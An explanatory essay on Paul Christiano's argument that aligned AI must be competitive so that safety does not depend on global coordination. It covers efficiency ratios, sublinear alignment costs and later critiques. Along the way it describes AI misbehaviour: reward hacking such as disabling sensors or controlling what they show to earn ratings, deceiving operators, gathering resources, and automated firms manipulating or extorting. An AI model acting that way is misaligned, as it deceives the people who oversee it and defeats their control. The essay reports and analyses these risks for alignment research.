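# Competitive alignment as an alternative to relying on global coordination

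## Prosaic alignment and the problem it set out to solve

Prosaic alignment is the study of how to align advanced AI systems built by scaling up existing learning methods, without a new theory of how intelligence works. The computer scientist Paul Christiano set out the programme in a series of blog posts, most of them from 2016 to 2018. He held that an aligned system has to be competitive, meaning nearly as cheap and capable as any other system that could be built with the technology of the day. Otherwise, he argued, the developers who accept the most risk would get ahead, and only an agreement among all developers could prevent that. He did not think anybody could count on such an agreement.

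### How a trained system can go wrong

A deep-learning system is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training program sets these numbers, rather than a person. In supervised learning, developers give the network examples, such as photographs with the correct labels, and the program measures how far each output falls from the correct one. It then shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the network gets most of the examples right, and usually similar new inputs too. Reinforcement learning uses a score, called the reward, instead of correct answers. The system acts, for instance in a game, and the training program adjusts the network so that actions that led to high reward become more frequent.

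Both procedures select for whatever scores well. Developers get what they wanted only to the extent that the score matches what they wanted, and only in situations similar to those in training.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts the resulting accidents by where in the process the fault arises, using a fictional office-cleaning robot as an example. Sometimes the designers have specified the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes might switch off its own vision or cover the messes with something opaque. The paper calls this reward hacking. In other cases the designers know what they want but can't practically check it often. The robot should throw away stray candy wrappers and set aside stray cellphones,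 but it can't ask everybody in the office whether they have lost anything each time it picks something up. Even with the right objective, the learning process can cause accidents. The robot might try a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or carry habits that were harmless in an office onto a factory floor.

The obvious fixes have flaws. A designer can subtract reward for a broken vase, but a robot might break many other things in an office, and no list covers them all. The designer could instead penalise any change to the environment, measured as the distance between the room's present and initial states. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the robot would then also resist changes from other sources, including the people around it. A better penalty compares what happens with what would have happened had the robot stayed passive. That requires a definition of "passive", and suddenly stopping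 would not qualify for a robot carrying a heavy box. This robot is imaginary, but Amodei and colleagues wrote the paper to propose experiments. They also thought that one could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines.

Christiano was more worried about the extreme end. In November 2016, he gave the example of an automated company trained by reinforcement learning to maximise profit. While the company is weak, the law can keep it in check, and its shareholders can collect its profits as long as they control its computers and reward signal. A far more capable version might make and sell cheaper goods than any human firm, but it might also sway government policy, extort and manipulate. Christiano saw no ready way to make such a system represent even its own shareholders. He gave more everyday examples in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours'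 *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. If it is easy to train machines to raise profits, draw visitors to websites or make users press an approval button, and machines come to make most decisions, then the world will increasingly be organised to produce profits, visits and button presses, whatever people wanted from it.

Human judgement can substitute for a missing score, up to a point. A developer could train a system to draw up city plans that sound good to human planners. But training it to plan cities better than any human planner would require either a judge who is better than people or billions of dollars to build the plans and see how they turn out. Christiano used this example in February 2017 to explain why the difficulty grows as systems pass human ability.

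### Why start with prosaic AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. Christiano called an AGI "prosaic" if it can replicate human behaviour without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Its developers would learn details, such as which network designs and training tricks work best, but nothing that changes the alignment problem.

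Christiano put the chance that people will build AGI in this way at more than 10 percent, without a model to support the figure. He argued that nobody had a convincing case against the possibility, and that over thirty years learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that depend on understanding how to think. He also guessed that somebody in 1990 who had to write down a concrete way that an AGI might work could easily have put 10 to 20 percent of their probability on the same family of methods. Both figures are guesses, but he only needed the chance to be large enough that it would be reckless not to prepare for it, and 10 percent is enough for that.

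The main argument for starting at once is that researchers would gain little by waiting. In 2016 they could already write a program that might, with enough computing power and tuning, learn to perform at a superhuman level. They had nothing comparable for alignment, only research proposals that nobody knew how to turn into code. Christiano accepted that having the finished AI might let researchers work several times more efficiently, but he did not expect it to supply the missing idea.

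He also bounded how much researchers could gain by waiting for details. Suppose the right alignment method depends on some unknown fact, such as which of several network architectures wins out, and the likeliest architecture has probability *p*. A researcher who bets on that architecture today does relevant work with probability *p*, so knowing the answer in advance would speed up progress by a factor of at most 1/*p*. With four equally likely architectures, the factor is four. The usefulness of this bound depends on the assumption that the options are few and that researchers can name them now. For prosaic AI, that is nearly true by definition, because AI that relied on an option nobody had thought of would not be prosaic.

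Timing strengthened the argument. Christiano saw a significant chance that, if prosaic AGI is possible at all, broadly human-level systems would arrive within 10 to 20 years. Using rough rules about diminishing returns, he guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as valuable if AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI arrives later. AGI is also most likely to be prosaic if it arrives early, because there is less time for a conceptual breakthrough. Even if a breakthrough does come, the resulting AGI will probably still use many of the same techniques, so some of the work will carry over.

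Christiano considered the worry that alignment might turn out to be very easy, which would make the effort a waste. He replied that researchers should then be able to solve it quickly and move on to something else. He took more seriously the opposite worry, that aligning prosaic AI is impossible, but he thought nobody had come close to showing this. Claiming that a problem has no solution means making a claim about every possible solution, much like claiming that nobody can break into a given computer system. He added that a real demonstration of impossibility would be valuable, because developers would then know that they have to rely on coordination.

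### What "aligned" means

In April 2018, Christiano defined an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This definition leaves aside the system's knowledge and ability. Christiano compared the system to a human assistant who believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, when in fact H prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned, because the assistant was trying to get H what H wants. More knowledge would improve the assistant's work without making the assistant more aligned.

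An aligned system can therefore still do harm by misreading an instruction, failing to foresee a side effect, or even building an unaligned successor while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano accepted this to isolate the part of the problem he considered most urgent. The resulting definition excludes other problems, including how to help people work out what they value and how to protect those values from manipulation by other AI systems. Someone who thinks these are just as urgent will find the definition too narrow, and may suspect that defining "alignment" this way settles a question of priorities that should be argued separately. When pressed, Christiano agreed that nobody should rank research problems on the basis of how they define a term.

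He also called the definition extremely imprecise. It's unclear what "trying" means for a neural network. He thought it was a mistake to assume that a system tries to achieve whatever objective its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive success, yet people do not generally aim to have as many descendants as possible. Similarly, a developer could choose a perfect reward and still end up with a system that pursues a different goal. "What H wants" is even harder to define, and Christiano counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

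The terminology changed over the period when these texts were published. Christiano at first used the term "AI control problem", following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Christiano (2016), in *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”*, ordered the three terms from broad to narrow. "Safety" covered every risk from AI, "control" meant getting systems to try to do the right thing, and "alignment" meant building systems that share human values. In 2017 he began to use "alignment" for what he had called "control". *My recent posts*, a roundup he wrote for other researchers, still lists the essay on prosaic AI under its original title, *Prosaic AI control*. Some of the early texts also use "benign" where later ones use "aligned".

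### The people and institutions

Christiano is the central figure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists him at Berkeley in 2016, and by the following February he was at OpenAI. Filan (2021), introducing him on a podcast about AI risk, said that he received his doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and later ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center, where he was working at the end of 2021. His co-authors on the 2016 paper worked in machine learning: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford. Few others were doing such work. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that each big machine-learning conference now had a few papers aimed squarely at getting AI to do what people want, up from one or none.

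The doubters worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group whose best-known members were Eliezer Yudkowsky and its executive director, Nate Soares. They agreed with Christiano that a highly intelligent system can have a silly goal, and that advanced systems will by default gather resources and deceive their operators, whatever their goals are. Both sides also expected that maximizing a plausible-looking objective usually gives a strange and bad result, and that patching one such failure tends to produce another. In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Soares illustrated the danger with Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and cannot get it to stop.

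MIRI's researchers and Christiano disagreed about whether anyone can align a system found by blind search through possible networks. MIRI's researchers thought that such a search can produce a working system without resolving what is confusing about intelligence. If a network learns to guess which mathematical statements are true, its designers have a useful guesser but still do not understand how to reason well about unproved statements. MIRI's researchers thought that without that understanding, designers could not explain why the system does what it does and had no good reason to call it aligned, so they preferred to work out the principles first. Christiano suspected that the details of good reasoning may be as messy as biology, with no tidy set of principles to find. He took the success of deep learning as some evidence for this.

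MIRI also did some work on machine learning. A research proposal by Taylor and colleagues (2016) addressed two problems with such systems: how to specify the right objective, and how to avoid harm when the objective does not quite match what designers intended. Jessica Taylor, its first author, also wrote the fullest account of the disagreement between MIRI and Christiano, and found the intuitions on both sides at least somewhat compelling.

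### The texts and their dates

Online forums republished several of these posts in late 2018 and early 2019, and the copies carry the later dates. The dates below are the original dates where a record survives.

- Undated: Christiano, in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, listed about forty early posts on the design of "safe, efficient AI systems". A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, supported the blog.
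- Undated: *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* asks how good a technical solution has to be when society coordinates imperfectly.
- June 2016: Amodei and colleagues published their list of practical safety problems.
- 14 November 2016: Christiano (2016), in *Handling destructive technology*, argued that solving AI control only delays the need for global coordination and is worth doing anyway.
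- 19 November 2016: Christiano published the essay on prosaic AI and, on the same day, his comparison of "safety", "control" and "alignment".
- 6 February 2017: Christiano asked that alignment methods be secure, competitive and scalable, that is, that they hold up in the worst case, cost little extra and keep working as the underlying AI grows stronger.
- By 16 February 2017: Taylor's account of the disagreement was out, to judge by MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), which mentions a post on why Christiano and MIRI were pursuing different research.
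- 24 February 2018: Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, made the case that AI will probably advance gradually, without a sudden leap by one small group.
- 7 April 2018: Christiano published his definition of alignment.
- 2018: 80,000 Hours released its interview, in which Christiano went through most of these positions aloud, competition among developers included.

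## The argument from competition, premise by premise

Christiano made the case for competitive alignment in two steps. In November 2016 he described what would happen if people could stay in control of powerful AI only by holding it back. In February 2017 he drew the consequence for research. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. People can always avoid unsafe AI systems, at some cost.
2. Whoever skips that cost gains an advantage over those who pay it.
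3. Some people will skip it.
4. If AI is powerful enough, even a few such defectors can overtake everyone else.
5. Preventing this takes coordination, because no developer can do it alone.
6. Coordination gets harder as the cost of safety rises.

Conclusion: alignment research should make that cost as small as possible.

The first premise is nearly trivial. Christiano pointed out that a developer can always build a spreadsheet instead of an AI system, which is safe but gives up everything the AI could have done. A more realistic precaution is not to let powerful systems act on their own, or to limit them enough for their operators to keep control. Everyone might agree to do this, but Christiano worried that each party could then gain economically by skimping on the precautions, and that this gain would grow with the power of the technology, a problem he compared to that of nuclear weapons.

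He thought that humanity "could probably handle this situation" and did not predict that such an agreement would fail, but he saw a significant risk of trouble. He also saw few other ways in which humanity could permanently ruin its future. He expected the risk to be higher if AI advances surprisingly fast, alignment turns out to be very hard, politics are tense, many separate groups develop AI, or there is a stock of idle computing power that a new method could use immediately.

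### The automated companies

Christiano's example was the profit-maximising automated company, which he imagined as a decentralised autonomous organisation, meaning an organisation that software runs without human managers.

Christiano thought such companies would probably benefit humanity, even if they reinvested everything they earned, as long as shareholders and the law could still control them. But as AI improves, the companies become much more powerful than their owners and the police, and nobody has a ready way to govern a world full of such companies.

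Suppose that most shareholders foresee this and require a person to approve every large decision. A rival company without this rule decides faster and sells the same goods for less. It takes customers from the careful companies and invests the proceeds in growth. Each careful owner now has a reason to drop the rule, although the owners as a group would be better off if everybody kept it. Owners don't have to be malicious to drop it, because the unsafe company pays them well for as long as they can control it, and they may well expect to notice in time if they start to lose control.

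Noticing a problem in time might not help. In his conversation with Filan, Christiano said that people who stop delegating work to AI need something else to delegate it to. If nothing else is comparably efficient, they have no good way to opt out.

Some people might also choose an unsafe system for reasons other than profit. *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* mentions users who share the values the system pursues, or who welcome the spread of intelligence for its own sake. Others might use it because somebody with such values subsidises them. A cheaper method of alignment would persuade an owner who only wants profit, but might not persuade somebody who prefers the unaligned system.

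### Competitive pressure and secure property

In 2018 Christiano told 80,000 Hours that competition among developers was, in a way, "the only reason there's a problem." He thought the term "arms race" was too narrow for this competitive pressure, because the pressure doesn't require hostile states or even a conflict.

To explain, he imagined a world in which everybody owns some land and resources that nobody can take away. A cautious person could then ignore the rush to build AI, stay on their land and take as long as they liked to understand the technology, without losing anything they own because others moved faster.

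The real world differs from this because violence can take property away and most resources don't belong to anybody yet. Christiano gave the example of two countries, one of them ten years ahead in technology. He thought that everyone would expect the leading country to expand into space first and, over the very long run, to claim more of the resources there. A country that falls behind because it is cautious therefore loses part of its share even if the two never fight.

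He qualified the remark almost at once, saying that most people want nicer things next year, so many would use AI as soon as it was practical even if nobody forced them to hurry. He guessed that without competition the problem would be "maybe a third as large".

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attributes more of the danger to competition. In Gan's economic model, three AI companies compete for a commercial prize by choosing how much of their computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. A catastrophe would destroy what all three have. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. A common rule that maximises their joint payoff would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance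 of catastrophe to about 4 percent.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and did not estimate them from data. The model also leaves out most of what Christiano had in mind when he said a third of the problem would remain. Its companies gain nothing from serving customers, so no one's desire for better products next year conflicts with the common rule.

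This impatience for better products strengthens the case for competitive alignment. An agreement among rivals would not make people less impatient, but an aligned system that works as well as an unaligned one would give them those products without the added risk.

### How far the evidence supports the premises

If safety measures reduce efficiency, a firm that skips them is more efficient by definition. Whether that efficiency brings in customers and money is an empirical question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may face a competitive disadvantage, for example by losing market share while they delay a release for more testing.

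Safety is not always a competitive disadvantage. Rose (2019), in *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*, asked what use it would be to build a much safer car if few people bought it. Christiano replied in the comments that buyers care somewhat about safety, and that legislators may regulate it when the harm falls mostly on others. If safety costs little and the moral case is clear, the few manufacturers might all invest in it. Some alignment work also improves the product, because a system that ignores its user's wishes is worth little to that user. Skipping safety is probably most profitable where customers can't see the difference.

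There is some evidence that people will take such risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But only programmes near the front of the field matter here, and the count doesn't show how many of these are that advanced.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.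 Participants often chose the unsafe option even in the 90 percent group, which did not differ significantly from the 60 percent group. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind also tended to choose it more often.

If AI developers behave like the players in the experiment, one defector will lead others to defect. But the experiment's rules gave unsafe development an advantage, so the results can't show that such an advantage exists in real AI development. The risk in the experiment also fell on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm careful developers too.

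The risk of a shared disaster gives rivals a reason to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)* analyses a game between two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises at a fixed pace, and whenever the more advanced firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Two equally advanced firms both pause unless they are too far above the threshold, in which case they race. Gan, describing work of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh, reports that perpetual racing is possible when the risk is low but not when it is high, and that firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities.

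Defection is therefore not inevitable, at least between two firms that understand the danger and want to survive it. Christiano needed only the weaker claim that someone with access to powerful AI would underestimate the risk, accept it or welcome the result.

The argument depends most heavily on the claim that a few defectors can overtake everyone else. Most laws work tolerably well even though some people break them. States can collect taxes despite tax evasion, for instance, because the evaders don't gain enough power to take over the country. If careless AI developers remained a small part of the economy, an agreement that most developers kept would be good enough. Almost everybody has to comply only if the careless developers can outgrow the rest.

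This claim also has the least direct evidence. Christiano wrote only that a small number of defectors "may be able to" overtake an honest majority rapidly. Whether they can depends on how much more productive their systems are, how quickly that advantage compounds, and how the majority responds, since governments could restrict unsafe systems or confiscate the resources those systems control. If the efficiency gap is small enough, the majority would have plenty of time to react, and the claim is false for practical purposes.

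Gan calculated that if a single company adopts the pace of the common rule alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. A developer with a long lead has more freedom. In his reply to Rose, Christiano accepted that leaders willing to invest in safety could survive a handicap roughly in line with their lead.

Some researchers also doubted that aligned AI has to match unaligned AI at most tasks. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI was more willing than Christiano to settle for a system with very narrow capabilities. If one such system could do enough to make the world safe, it would matter little that rivals outperformed it at most other tasks.

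### From the premises to the conclusion

The remaining premise, that coordination gets harder as the efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems grows, is the best supported by plain reasoning. *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* argues that a larger gap gives people a stronger incentive to defect, leaves less time to organise, requires a larger share of people to comply, and makes failure more damaging. If unsafe systems are only slightly more efficient, the places with the most efficient economies could act by themselves, and their rules would only have to make unsafe projects a little harder. But the rules have to hold nearly everywhere if unsafe systems are many times more efficient.

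Even if all six premises are true, the conclusion follows only if research can reduce the competitive disadvantage of aligning AI and is a better use of effort than improving coordination directly. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano said he thought outcomes depend more on how people behave, including how much they invest and whether they reach agreements, than on technical research done in advance. But he considered it "incredibly cheap" to increase that research by 10 percent, while a similar change in people's behaviour would be an enormous project. Because his case for technical work was that it was easy to expand, the case would weaken as the field grew.

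A developer who saves money on alignment could spend it on moving faster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competing developers who divide their resources between performance and safety. In this model, cheaper computing power can make development safer or more dangerous, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more of it. The result doesn't carry over directly to a cheaper method of alignment, because cheaper computing power helps with both kinds of work.

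Competition can in turn widen the efficiency gap between aligned and unaligned systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would probably leave less time for alignment research and draw resources away from it. Developers would then face a larger gap just when they were least willing to accept one. The six premises take the size of the gap as given, so they leave out this effect.

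### Easing coordination and replacing it

Christiano sometimes presented technical progress and coordination as alternatives. He told 80,000 Hours that either people would have to agree to resist competitive pressure, or researchers would have to remove the trade-off between effective and beneficial AI. If the trade-off were completely removed, an owner who wanted only profit would have no reason to choose an unaligned system. Somebody who preferred unaligned AI could still build it, but would gain no advantage over others.

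Short of that, some coordination remains necessary. Christiano expected people to manage it up to a point, and wrote in February 2017 that "society will be able and willing to pay some efficiency cost" for reliable alignment. He wanted researchers to keep that loss of efficiency small so that coordination would be as easy as possible. This aim is more modest than doing without coordination, and it is the most that the premises support. They require only a loss that society can bear, which need not be the smallest possible.

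In the interview he described an agreement under which all developers commit to the same minimum safety standard. Once everyone has committed and others can check that they comply, nobody can get ahead by cutting corners on safety. A more competitive method makes such a standard easier to accept and less tempting to break. He told Rose that with competitive methods, the coordination required "may be fairly mild".

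Coordination needs technical progress too. In the same reply, Christiano observed that if nobody knows how to build a safe car, nobody will drive one, however much people care about safety. Regulators could at most keep cars off the road.

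## What it means for an aligned system to be competitive

The argument from competition favours methods that align a system without putting it at much of a disadvantage. To judge whether a method does this, researchers have to decide which disadvantages to count and which rival system to compare against. Christiano's answer changed between his early posts and 2018, and later writers divided the question differently. A method can do well on one of their measures and badly on another.

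### Efficiency as a ratio of costs

In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano used "efficient" to mean roughly what "competitive" later meant. He called a system safe if it works as its users would want and, in particular, leaves them in control of most of the money and influence it acquires.

He then put a rough number on each property. Efficiency is the cost of the cheapest system that can do a task, divided by the cost of the system being measured. If the cheapest system costs $90 and the safe one costs $100, the safe one is 90 percent efficient. Safety is the share of the output that the user can expect to capture, with the rest going to any other ends the system pursues.

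In the simplest version of the model, output rises in proportion to efficiency, so the user's return is proportional to efficiency multiplied by safety. Suppose a user can choose between a completely safe system that is 40 percent efficient and a fully efficient system that diverts half of its output. The safe system gives the user 40 percent of what the best technology could produce, and the unsafe one gives 50 percent. A user who cares only about their own return will pick the unsafe system. If the safe system were 90 percent efficient, the same user would pick it instead.

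Christiano noted that many futurists expect a system's safety to be close to either zero or one, meaning that it either serves its user or doesn't. The model can accommodate this because it treats safety as an average. A system with a 95 percent chance of complete loyalty and a 5 percent chance of keeping everything for itself counts as 95 percent safe. So does a system that reliably diverts a twentieth of its output, though most people would much prefer the second system if the whole economy were at stake. Christiano acknowledged that many unsafe systems may not fit the model at all, and he didn't want to rely on conclusions that depend heavily on it.

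Under Christiano's definition of efficiency, human supervision also becomes less affordable as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a person checks each piece of an AI system's work for $50. If the work costs $500, the check adds 10 percent. If cheaper computing cuts the cost of the work to $5, the same check raises the total to $55, eleven times the cost of the work alone. Christiano concluded that efficient systems must in the long run need almost no human labour.

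Christiano thought there was a good chance that society could handle a 10 percent efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems, but probably not a tenfold one. He therefore saw more value in raising the efficiency of safe systems from 10 to 90 percent than from 1 to 10 percent, and saw no need to reach 100 percent. These thresholds are his judgement of what societies can manage, and he did not derive them from the model.

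### Costs that grow more slowly than the system

In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (2017), Christiano set a standard for what should happen as systems grow, whereas an efficiency of 90 percent describes one system at one time. Ideally, aligned AI would be as efficient and capable as the best AI anyone could build by any means. Aligning a system would not take extra engineering in each domain or much more data or computation, and the alignment method would not require developers to use particular techniques or prevent them from using others.

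He made this more precise by asking for "sublinear" overhead, meaning that as AI systems become more powerful, the fraction of resources that goes into alignment research and into extra work while the systems run should fall towards zero.

For example, suppose a project spends $1 million in total, half of it on alignment, and the alignment cost grows as the total cost to the power 0.7. When the total grows a thousandfold, to $1 billion, the alignment cost grows by a factor of 1,000^0.7, or about 126, from $500,000 to about $63 million. That is about 6 percent of the new total. If the alignment cost had grown linearly with the total, it would have reached $500 million and still made up half.

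In general, if the alignment cost grows as the total cost to the power *a*, the alignment share changes in proportion to the total cost to the power *a* − 1. The share shrinks whenever *a* is below one, and much faster when *a* is far below one. The following figures all start from a share of 50 percent.

| Power *a* | Alignment share after thousandfold growth | Growth needed to bring the share down to 10 percent |
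|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1.6% | 25-fold |
| 0.7 | about 6% | about 210-fold |
| 0.9 | about 25% | about 10 million-fold |
| 1 | 50% | no amount is enough |

Safety measures fall in different places on this scale. A training method that researchers invent once and reuse on every larger system requires almost no extra work as systems grow. A second network that checks every output, and is always a tenth of the size of the first, adds overhead that grows linearly with the size of the first. Engineering that developers must repeat for medicine, law and every other field grows with the number of fields.

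A ban on a technique is harder to account for, because it doesn't appear in anyone's budget. The developer loses the systems they could have built with that technique.

Alignment methods can also stop working as the underlying machine learning improves. Researchers then have to keep repairing them, which is one reason Christiano asked for scalable methods as well as competitive ones. He thought continuing repairs would be acceptable if they required far less investment than making AI more capable, but he thought it was easy to be too optimistic about that.

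The sublinear standard requires the share of the budget that a method takes to shrink as the budget grows, but it doesn't limit how large that share can be. A method that always takes 5 percent fails the standard, even though it leaves systems 95 percent efficient, which is better than the 90 percent that Christiano had earlier thought good enough. A method with an exponent of 0.9 passes, even though it still takes a quarter of the budget after thousandfold growth. If AI becomes dangerous early in that growth, the 5 percent method would be much better.

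### A concrete system to match

Nobody knows what "the best AI that we could build by any means" would look like, so researchers can't measure a proposal against it. In March 2018 Christiano described using a particular, possibly unaligned AI design as the benchmark instead. He would work out how that design could cause trouble, then look for a safer variant that performs nearly as well.

One of his benchmarks has three parts that developers train in parallel:

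- The first part chooses actions. It learns in roughly the way that AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to choose moves. It searches ahead through possible sequences of actions, and the training program adjusts its network to predict what the search will find best.
- The second part predicts what the system will observe after each action.
- The third part predicts how people would score a sequence of actions and predicted observations. It learns this from scores that people have actually given, mostly for the sequences that look most promising to the system.

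Christiano thought such a system could plausibly outcompete humans decisively if it used very powerful networks, but he also expected it to be dangerous. It could often earn high ratings more easily by controlling what its sensors show than by improving the world, like the cleaning robot that switches off its own vision. People would find this harder to catch as the system's plans became more complicated. The system might also acquire goals other than the one its training rewarded.

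Researchers can use a benchmark like this to estimate the drawbacks of each design change, such as how much more computation a system needs when a better-informed form of judgement replaces the human scores. But a method that matches one benchmark may not match another, and a rival might build something no researcher anticipated. Christiano kept several benchmarks, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

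### Training, running and performance

A single cost ratio combines what developers spend to make a system with how well the system works afterwards. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, separated the two. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, found competitiveness "a bit of a murky concept" and replaced it with a pair of questions:

- Training competitiveness: could a team, or group of teams, with a reasonable lead afford the training method without throwing that lead away completely?
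- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do what people want advanced AI for, such as filling the economic roles they have in mind for it?

Hubinger's first question is more lenient than Christiano's 2017 standard, because it lets a careful team use most of its lead for alignment. The answer also depends on how far ahead the team is. A method that adds eight months to training would pass for a team a year ahead of its rivals and fail for a team three months ahead.

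The second question rules out some safe proposals. Hubinger's extreme example was doing nothing, which cannot directly cause a catastrophe but leaves the world no better off. He wanted a safe system to also reduce the danger from other AI, for instance by showing how to build safe systems or by being powerful enough to help with further alignment research.

His survey applies both questions to each proposal. One of them, imitative amplification, starts with a person who answers questions with help from the current model. The model then learns to imitate these assisted answers, which makes it a better assistant after each round. In the limit, the model would imitate an enormous tree of people who consult one another. Periodically, the person and an earlier version of the model inspect the new version for deception and other dangerous behaviour.

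Hubinger thought this approach would probably be competitive to train for work that is mainly thinking, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. It could still fail if the models were so opaque that they rarely passed the inspection. The finished model's performance depends on whether people can always break a hard task into easier ones. If some tasks need a flash of insight that no hierarchy of people working on subtasks can reproduce, the model will be worse at them, even if it costs little to train.

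Another proposal would use reinforcement learning in a simulated world that rewards honesty and cooperation, and then inspect the trained system for deception. This could cost far more than training a model to predict text, because the system has to generate its own training data by acting and learns little from each attempt. The features that make the simulated world safe might also make it harder to simulate. But if powerful AI turned out to require reinforcement learning, careless developers would have to pay for it too, and its cost relative to text prediction would no longer matter.

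Alignment does not always reduce performance. Hubinger pointed out that a model whose objective depends on the consequences of its answers might simplify those answers to make the person consulting it easier to predict, which would make them less useful. Training the model to ignore such consequences, which he discussed mainly as a protection against deception, could therefore improve its work.

A system may be cheap to train and able to do everything people want, yet slow or expensive to use. Developers pay for training once, but the cost of using the system recurs with every task. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished the extra cost of creating a safe AI from the extra cost of using it. His example was a safety measure that makes a system run a thousand times slower, which would quickly cut people off from most of the benefits they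 built it for.

Recent experiments measure part of what makes an aligned system competitive. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied automated alignment researchers, AI systems that propose training methods and data to make other models safer. The goal was to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) while preserving the model's general capability. Across ten kinds of failure, the best methods significantly reduced the behaviour they targeted, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the original target model.

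A model that keeps its general capability after additional training passes part of the test for performance competitiveness, but this doesn't show how much the training cost. A sublinear cost would also become negligible only after growth by much more than a factor of 4.7.

### How strict the standard should be

Christiano's 2017 standard is stricter than the argument from competition requires, since he expected society to bear some loss of efficiency. One of his reasons for strictness was easier coordination, and the other concerned researchers' judgement.

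Researchers can easily tell whether an alignment method is plausibly competitive, but if it isn't, they will find it very hard to say how far it falls short. For example, a method that forbids developers to use a certain technique is clearly uncompetitive in general, since developers who ignore the ban have more options. The size of the disadvantage depends on how useful the technique becomes, which nobody knows yet. Christiano thought that people in this position tend to decide that the loss will probably be all right, and turn out to be too optimistic. Requiring full competitiveness helps them stay honest, because they don't have to guess how large the loss will be.

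In his 2020 survey, for example, Hubinger considered it an open question whether powerful AI would require explicitly training agents, as reinforcement learning does. Somebody who proposed an alignment method without reinforcement learning therefore couldn't have known whether leaving it out would barely matter or would make the system useless for most purposes.

Christiano had a related reason to want methods that work with many different techniques. A method that works in every situation researchers can foresee is more likely to work in situations they can't foresee.

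These are good reasons to aim high, but they don't show that a method would fail if it made systems modestly less competitive. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raised this objection after an online forum republished the post in January 2019. He found Christiano's requirements very difficult to satisfy and did not think they were strictly necessary for a good outcome. As he understood it, Christiano wanted researchers to aim for something that would certainly be sufficient and to lower their requirements only if they ran into a fundamental obstacle. Shah worried most that the requirements might be impossible to meet and that nobody would ever find this out.

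His example concerned security, the requirement that a system never fail catastrophically, even in the worst case. Researchers might spend years looking for a method that provably meets this requirement when none exists, and never find the obstacle that makes it impossible. Meanwhile, the systems developers build might be robust enough never to fail catastrophically, so most of the research would have been useless.

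The same could happen with competitiveness. Researchers might reject a method because its overhead stays at 5 percent, and spend years searching for one whose percentage overhead shrinks.

Christiano had partly anticipated this in the post. He thought the problem might be solvable with only slightly weaker requirements. He also argued, as he had for prosaic AI in general, that if some obstacle ruled that out, finding the obstacle would be valuable in itself.

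This reply works only if researchers can recognise obstacles. Shah doubted that they could, because he expected theory and experiments to give them intuitions about what is hard, but rarely anything as definite as an impossibility result. He was unsure of this too, and gave the objection less weight once he had restated it as pessimism about conceptual thinking, because he could name a few cases where such thinking had been very important.

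Carlsmith set a lower bar, under which people have solved the alignment problem if they build superintelligent AI agents, far better than any human expert at nearly every kind of thinking, and can safely gain the main benefits of these agents' abilities without losing control. He distinguished this from "fully competitive safety", which would let careful developers scale up safely to the most powerful AI possible while keeping pace with extremely careless rivals. That would require an extremely low alignment tax, as the total extra burden of having an aligned system is often called.

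He thought "adequately competitive safety" is enough, meaning an alignment tax low enough that nobody loses control of their systems under the competition that actually exists. Most developers have their own reasons to avoid losing control, so better information about the danger or shared safety techniques might make careless ones more careful. He made an exception for anyone who wants the most powerful system possible and doesn't care what values it has. He also expected the first safe superintelligent systems to do most of the work of aligning their successors, so people today don't need to solve that problem.

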